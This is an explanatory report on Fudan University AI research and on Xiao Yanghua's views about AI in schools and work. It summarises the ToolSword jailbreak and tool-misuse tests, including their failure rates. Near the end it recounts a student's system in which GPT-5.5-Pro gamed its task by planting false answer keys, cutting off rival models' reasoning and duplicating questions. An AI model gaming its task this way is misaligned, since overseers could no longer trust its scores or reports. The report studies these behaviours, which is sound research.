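Concordia AI classifies the Fudan paper under unlearning, which usually means removing something a model has already learned. Zhou and colleagues distinguish their method from unlearning because it prevents the model from learning the behaviour. The method is a promising safeguard for a company that runs the fine-tuning itself, but it cannot stop someone who downloads an open-weight model from making it harmful, because that person can leave the vectors out.

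### ToolSword's tests of tool use

In *ToolSword*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether 11 LLMs stayed safe when they could use tools. They built six scenarios covering the user's request, the choice of tool and the tool's output. Five scenarios had 55 test cases each, and the jailbreak scenario applied three attack methods to 55 requests. People checked the results by hand.

| Scenario | Average failure rate | GPT-4 | Humans |
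|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 63% | 64% | 4% |
| Harmful request with a jailbreak (range over three methods) | 52% to 70% | 36% to 71% | 4% |
| Tools with swapped names | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Tools whose descriptions warn of a danger | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| Harmful text in a tool's output | 91% | 100% | 0% |
| False or conflicting information in a tool's output | 96% | 100% | 29% |

Access to tools made some models less safe. Under one jailbreak, GPT-3.5-turbo complied with 13% of harmful requests in ordinary conversation and with all of them when it had tools, probably because its safety training covered conversations and did not carry over to tool use. The models also relied too heavily on their tools. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 answered common-sense questions correctly without tools, but repeated a tool's wrong answers to the same questions.

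Some of the failures have less to do with tools. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to repeat the harmful sentences, it did so 87% of the time. Low failure rates can also mislead. ChatGLM-3-6B, the smallest model, looked relatively safe with harmful tool output, but it recognised the danger in only 2% of cases and in 27% it stopped after receiving the output. A weak model may therefore become more dangerous as it gets better at using tools, even if its tendency to accept harmful content stays the same.

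All 11 models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The test design remains more relevant, because an agent that reads web pages or runs software still has to decide how far to trust the results. Ye and colleagues did not test a defence.

### Looking inside models with sparse autoencoders

The OpenMoss Lab page lists two main lines of interpretability research: dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders, and the analysis of attention, the mechanism an LLM uses to move information between words.

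At each layer, an LLM represents a token as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Single numbers rarely have a clear meaning, because the model packs many more concepts into the list than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to unpack them. It turns the list *x* into a much longer list *f*, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from it:

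*f* = TopK(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d*f* + *b*_d

TopK keeps the few largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* to make *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. Each entry in *f* is a feature. To work out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly, then increase or suppress it to see how the model's output changes. The rebuilt list *x̂* never matches *x* exactly, so some of the model's activity remains unexplained.

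For *Llama Scope* (October 2024), Zhengfu He, who had also worked on MOSS, trained 256 sparse autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B with Qiu and other colleagues. The autoencoders covered four positions in each of the model's 32 layers, with about 32,000 features in the smaller versions and 128,000 in the larger. The larger versions learned new features as well as more specific versions of those in the smaller ones. The team published the whole set, which saved other researchers the large expense of training their own.

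In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), He, Qiu and others turned to the attention layers of LLMs. These layers contain many units called heads, and several heads may share one job. The researchers replaced them with a larger number of simpler heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of the new heads carried out recognisable steps in arithmetic. Arithmetic is a good place to start because researchers know the correct answer, whereas a proposed feature for deception would be much harder to check.

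A second paper from 2025, *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*, addressed the many features in large sparse autoencoders that never activate and so waste computing power. The team found that the output of attention layers varies in far fewer directions than it has dimensions, so many features start out pointing in directions where the output barely varies. Starting them in the directions that the model uses cut the share of these dead features from 87% to below 1% in an autoencoder with a million features.

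In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), members of the team tracked features through successive stages of a model's training. Most began to form around the same point, and the more complex ones came later. Tracking features this way could eventually help developers notice when a worrying ability starts to appear, although the study did not test this.

### Qiu's statements on openness, general AI and safety

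In remarks that Shanghai Daily published in March 2023, soon after the launch of MOSS, Qiu compared the model to a "smart kid" who could not yet write poetry or solve problems but showed promise as an artificial general intelligence. He thought its ability to understand, learn and think deserved more attention than its store of facts. He said it could make up for missing knowledge by using tools, as people use dictionaries and search engines. He was right about the value of tools, but he was generous about the promise of a model that often got basic facts wrong.

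Qiu's team has consistently released its models openly, from MOSS to its speech and video models. Qiu has also supported some limits on openness, co-authoring an October 2023 watermarking paper that aimed to restrict what people could do with open-weight models.

The January 2024 paper on social norms, which Qiu co-wrote, called alignment crucial once agents take on tasks too complex for people to oversee. It recommended testing agents extensively in simulated societies before they affect the real world. Because Qiu wrote the paper with others, it is weaker evidence of his own priorities than his remarks about MOSS.

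## Xiao Yanghua's research and public views on AI

Long before chatbots, Xiao's laboratory worked on knowledge graphs, in which each entry links two things by a named relationship. A very small graph might hold only two facts:

- Fudan University → city → Shanghai
- Shanghai → country → China

A program can find out which country Fudan is in by following one link in the graph from Fudan to Shanghai and another from Shanghai to China. Anyone can check each step and correct a wrong entry. If the graph has no founding date for Fudan, the program finds nothing, whereas an LLM may make up a plausible date. But a person or program has to supply every fact in the graph.

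### From knowledge graphs to language models

Large knowledge graphs need more facts than people can enter by hand, so their builders extract facts from encyclopedias. DBpedia, the best-known early example, turns the partly structured data in Wikipedia articles into a graph, according to the survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2020). In 2017, Xiao and six co-authors published a Chinese counterpart, CN-DBpedia, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Automatic Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) lists under its subtitle, "A never-ending Chinese knowledge extraction system". The team reduced manual work by reusing the categories of existing knowledge bases and training a model to extract the facts, and the system then kept updating itself. A related project, CN-Probase, sorts things into categories, such as Shanghai under "city".

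CN-DBpedia covers tens of millions of entities and hundreds of millions of relationships, according to *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023). The paper also tested whether adding facts from a knowledge graph to a language model helps. On one English test of recognising relationships, which did not use CN-DBpedia, a model scored 84.9 out of 100 without added facts, 87.9 with facts matched to the text, and 85.6 with random facts. Random facts alone thus produced about a quarter of the gain seen with matched facts, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model is using the knowledge it received.

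Xiao moved to LLMs gradually. The dblp bibliography *Yanghua Xiao* lists at least 237 papers between 2008 and 2024. Its 2024 entries include a simulated group chat among AI agents, a survey of knowledge graphs that combine text with images, and a dataset of humorous replies.

### Research on distraction, planning and role-play

Some of the laboratory's LLM papers bear on reliability, although their authors do not present them as research on severe AI risks. *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?* (2024), by Wu, Xie and colleagues, comes closest. Many applications search a database and give the LLM whatever they find, including passages that are on the right topic but don't answer the question. The team wrote misleading passages that were unrelated, partly related or closely related to the question. The closely related passages misled models most easily,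 and the existing remedies the team tried had limited effect. Connecting an LLM to a store of facts may therefore not make it reliable, since the search step can introduce errors of its own.

*TravelPlanner* (2024), by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, tested AI agents on planning trips. Xiao was one of the senior authors, with collaborators in the United States. An agent had to search nearly four million travel records, including flights, hotels and restaurants, then produce a plan that met every condition in the request, such as a budget. The agent using GPT-4 succeeded on 0.6% of the benchmark's 1,225 requests. That result is long out of date as a measure of what agents can do, but the strict scoring is still useful because a plan that meets nine conditions and breaks the tenth may be worthless to the traveller.

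The laboratory has also done a lot of work on models that play characters. In *InCharacter* (2024), Wang, Xiao and colleagues examined whether such a model has its character's personality. Personality questionnaires work badly for this because the model may answer as an AI assistant instead of in character, so the team turned the questionnaire items into open interview questions and had another LLM score the answers. Across 32 characters and 14 psychological scales, the best agents' traits matched people's view of the characters 80.7% of the time.

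*CoSER* (2025), by Wang, Wang and colleagues, moved from measuring role-play to improving it. The researchers collected dialogue, background and inner thoughts for 17,966 characters from 771 well-known books. They trained two open-weight models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to play each character in a scene in turn. On a separate test, the larger model correctly predicted the decisions of characters in novels 93.47% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from memory, since LLM training data probably includes plot summaries of famous books.

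In both role-play papers, the goal is faithfulness to the character. A reliable way to measure a model's personality could aid safety by helping developers notice unwanted traits, but a model that plays a manipulative villain convincingly also scores well. Neither percentage measures whether a model stays harmless while in character.

There is no confirmed citation of Xiao or the Knowledge Works Lab in Concordia AI's reports or newsletters. Concordia could reasonably have counted the paper on irrelevant inputs as robustness research, but research on role-play and trip planning is outside its definition of frontier AI safety, and one qualifying paper would not have been enough for a listing.

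### From machine abilities to human ones

Xiao's public emphasis has changed since ChatGPT appeared. In late 2023, he said people would inevitably give machines cognitive skills to make their abilities more human-like, and described a "fantastic year" for people in the industry, according to Yicai Global's *AI + Androids Heralds Age of Embodied Intelligence, Experts Say*. At the 2024 Bund Conference, an annual technology event in Shanghai, he and Han Bicheng, who runs a bionic hand company, warned that widespread AI would reshape human nature and social relationships. They called for early guidelines that put people first, according to besthub.dev's *Human‑Machine Symbiosis and AI Ethics*.

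At the same conference in September 2026, he spoke about what he called "human development security" (人的发展安全). He argued that people gain abilities by trying things, getting feedback and correcting mistakes, so an AI system that does the task for them also removes the practice. According to 紫牛新闻's *外滩大会观察｜别让AI的进步，变成人类的退场* (2026), he made a similar argument about control, saying that autonomy means not only having many options but also being able to judge between them, choose and bear the consequences.

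Yang and Pan's experiments concern AI that takes control away from people by copying itself, whereas Xiao worries that people will hand over control task by task, for convenience, until they can no longer judge the results. Perfectly obedient AI would not solve that problem, but his argument also does little to address systems that resist correction. Yicai (第一财经) reported in *AI浪潮下的智能替代与螺旋上升* (2026) that its editor-in-chief, Yang Yudong, spoke at another forum the next day and called for a way to apply the brakes before AI begins to improve itself, which he said was more urgent than further technical breakthroughs.

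According to 白 (2026), in *AI进校园，可以慢一点！* ("AI can take its time entering schools"), Xiao has warned about AI's effects on education since late 2022. He still tells university students to embrace AI.

### A "nature reserve" for schools

In that interview, published in August 2026, Xiao said primary and secondary education should be a nature reserve that AI may not touch. One of his reasons is that judgement grows out of basic knowledge, and people without that knowledge can't tell when AI is wrong. He was replying to reformers who want to leave memorising, calculation and basic reasoning to AI so that students can concentrate on creativity and judgement. He thinks people can safely hand work over to AI only if they already know the field well enough to spot and correct its mistakes.

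He also thinks children need to struggle, because a child who asks AI after two minutes of thought misses the deeper pleasure of finding an answer after a long search. Xiao compared this with the physical decline of people who walk less because they have cars. They can make up for it with exercise, but he considers the loss of independent thought more serious because thinking and self-awareness are central to being human.

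Despite its name, the reserve would allow some uses of AI. Xiao would let AI mark exercises and identify what a child has not understood, as long as it did not think or create for the child. At home, he wants parents to start with the ethics of AI use, and his own child reads only printed books. He also said some countries legally bar under-18s from using iPads, but named none. Australia's well-known law keeps under-16s off social media but does not ban tablets.

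The best objection to a broad reserve is that the harm depends on how the AI is designed. Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024). Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but 17% worse once the researchers took it away. A tutoring version that gave hints written with teachers' help raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later loss. The later loss with the ordinary chatbot is what Xiao fears. The tutoring result supports his distinction between giving feedback and doing the child's thinking, but it is hard to reconcile with his language about keeping AI out.

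Wei Tao, chairman of an Ant Group data-security company, took a more permissive view at the September conference. He would use AI to answer questions, produce examples and vary exercises, but students would still do the work themselves. "The cost of a task can fall, but the intensity of training cannot," he said. In practice, his position is close to Xiao's. Qi Tao, a philosopher at Fudan, went further at the Yicai forum and proposed strict limits on AI use in education up to age 18.

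### The exam that students set for AI

Xiao recommends the opposite for universities, where he wants students to use AI fully but produce better work than it can alone. He built the final exam of his 2026 data-mining course around this idea, and 上观新闻's *4名大学生让AI考0分* (2026) reported the results.

Each of the 51 students wrote ten calculation questions, each with one correct answer and a full solution, and gave them to three AI models. Ten valid questions earned 60 marks. Each wrong answer from a model added 1.5 marks for DeepSeek V4-Flash, 2 for MiniMax M2.7 and 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to a total of 100. If DeepSeek and MiniMax got every question wrong, the student would still have only 95 marks, so full marks required at least two wrong answers from Claude.

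Fifty students got at least one model to answer wrongly at least once. Only four got any model to score zero, and nobody did so with Claude. The average mark was 85.7. One student put so much data in his questions that the models missed some of it. Another wrote ten multiple-choice questions that lacked a necessary assumption, so the right answer was always "none of the above".

Xiao saw that strong students could solve their own questions and aimed at real weaknesses in the models, while weak students changed the numbers in textbook exercises. He concluded that AI is widening the gap between them. The exam is poor evidence for this, because strong students would probably write better questions with or without AI. To show that the gap is growing, he would need to compare similar students who did and did not use AI over time. The models had to answer without software for exact calculation,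 so some of their "structural" weaknesses would probably disappear if they could run code.

One student's result was closer to AI safety. Xie Jinshu built a system in which GPT-5.5-Pro wrote questions and a script marked the three models' answers. The system often manipulated the test instead of writing hard questions. It planted false answers in the answer key, cut off the other models' reasoning by limiting output length, lowered their reasoning settings and submitted ten copies of one successful question. Xie added a reviewing model with human-written rules to block these tricks, and after four days the system had ten questions that all three models got wrong.

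Safety researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a system scores well without doing what its user wants. Xie's account is an anecdote from coursework and doesn't record how often each trick occurred. It is still a good example, because the instruction was ordinary and nobody was testing the model for cheating. It also supports Xiao's point about expertise, since Xie had to understand the task well enough to notice that the scores were false.

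Students also used AI outside the exam. They carried out their projects with GenericAgent, an agent that Xiao's team of teachers and students developed, and Xiao encouraged them to ask AI about unclear concepts before discussing them in class. This is in tension with his rule that only experts can safely hand work over to AI, though the two are compatible if students use AI to practise more and still check its answers, which is what the exam rewarded.

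### Entry-level work and regulation

Xiao applies the same reasoning to jobs. He said in September 2026 that new employees often start by gathering material, writing first drafts and checking details. If AI takes over those tasks and leaves only the high-level decisions, newcomers may have no way to become able to take responsibility for those decisions. He therefore thinks that equal access to AI is not enough for fairness, and that people also need some prior knowledge, a teacher or mentor, and the means to survive a failed attempt.

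Yang Yudong argued that AI will redefine work rather than take all of it. He cited a World Economic Forum forecast that by 2030 AI and other changes would displace 92 million jobs and create 170 million. Even if the forecast is right, it doesn't resolve Xiao's concern, because a net gain of 78 million jobs is little help to a graduate if most of those jobs require experience. Qi Tao objected more directly that AI can take over the work people do not want to do. Many office workers would welcome that, but beginners often learn by doing dull tasks. Employers could address both concerns by letting AI do routine work while reserving some of it for training, though this would cost them money that a competitor might save.

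On regulation, Xiao has been more specific about schools than about AI companies. The 2024 call for early guidelines, as besthub.dev recounts it, concerns how people apply AI and does not propose limits on training powerful models. *中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI legislation"), published in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* in June 2026, argues against early, strict and comprehensive rules, on the grounds that demands for them lump together risks that arise at different stages and in different settings, so that anxiety drives the law. It proposes matching the rules to what a system can do, how well it understands and the task it performs.

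The article does not address Xiao, and its criticism does little to weaken his proposal for schools, since he already distinguishes between children and adults and between feedback and doing the work. His call for general guidelines is more vulnerable, because a regulator cannot tell from "putting people first" which uses to restrict, and a company cannot tell from it when it has done enough.
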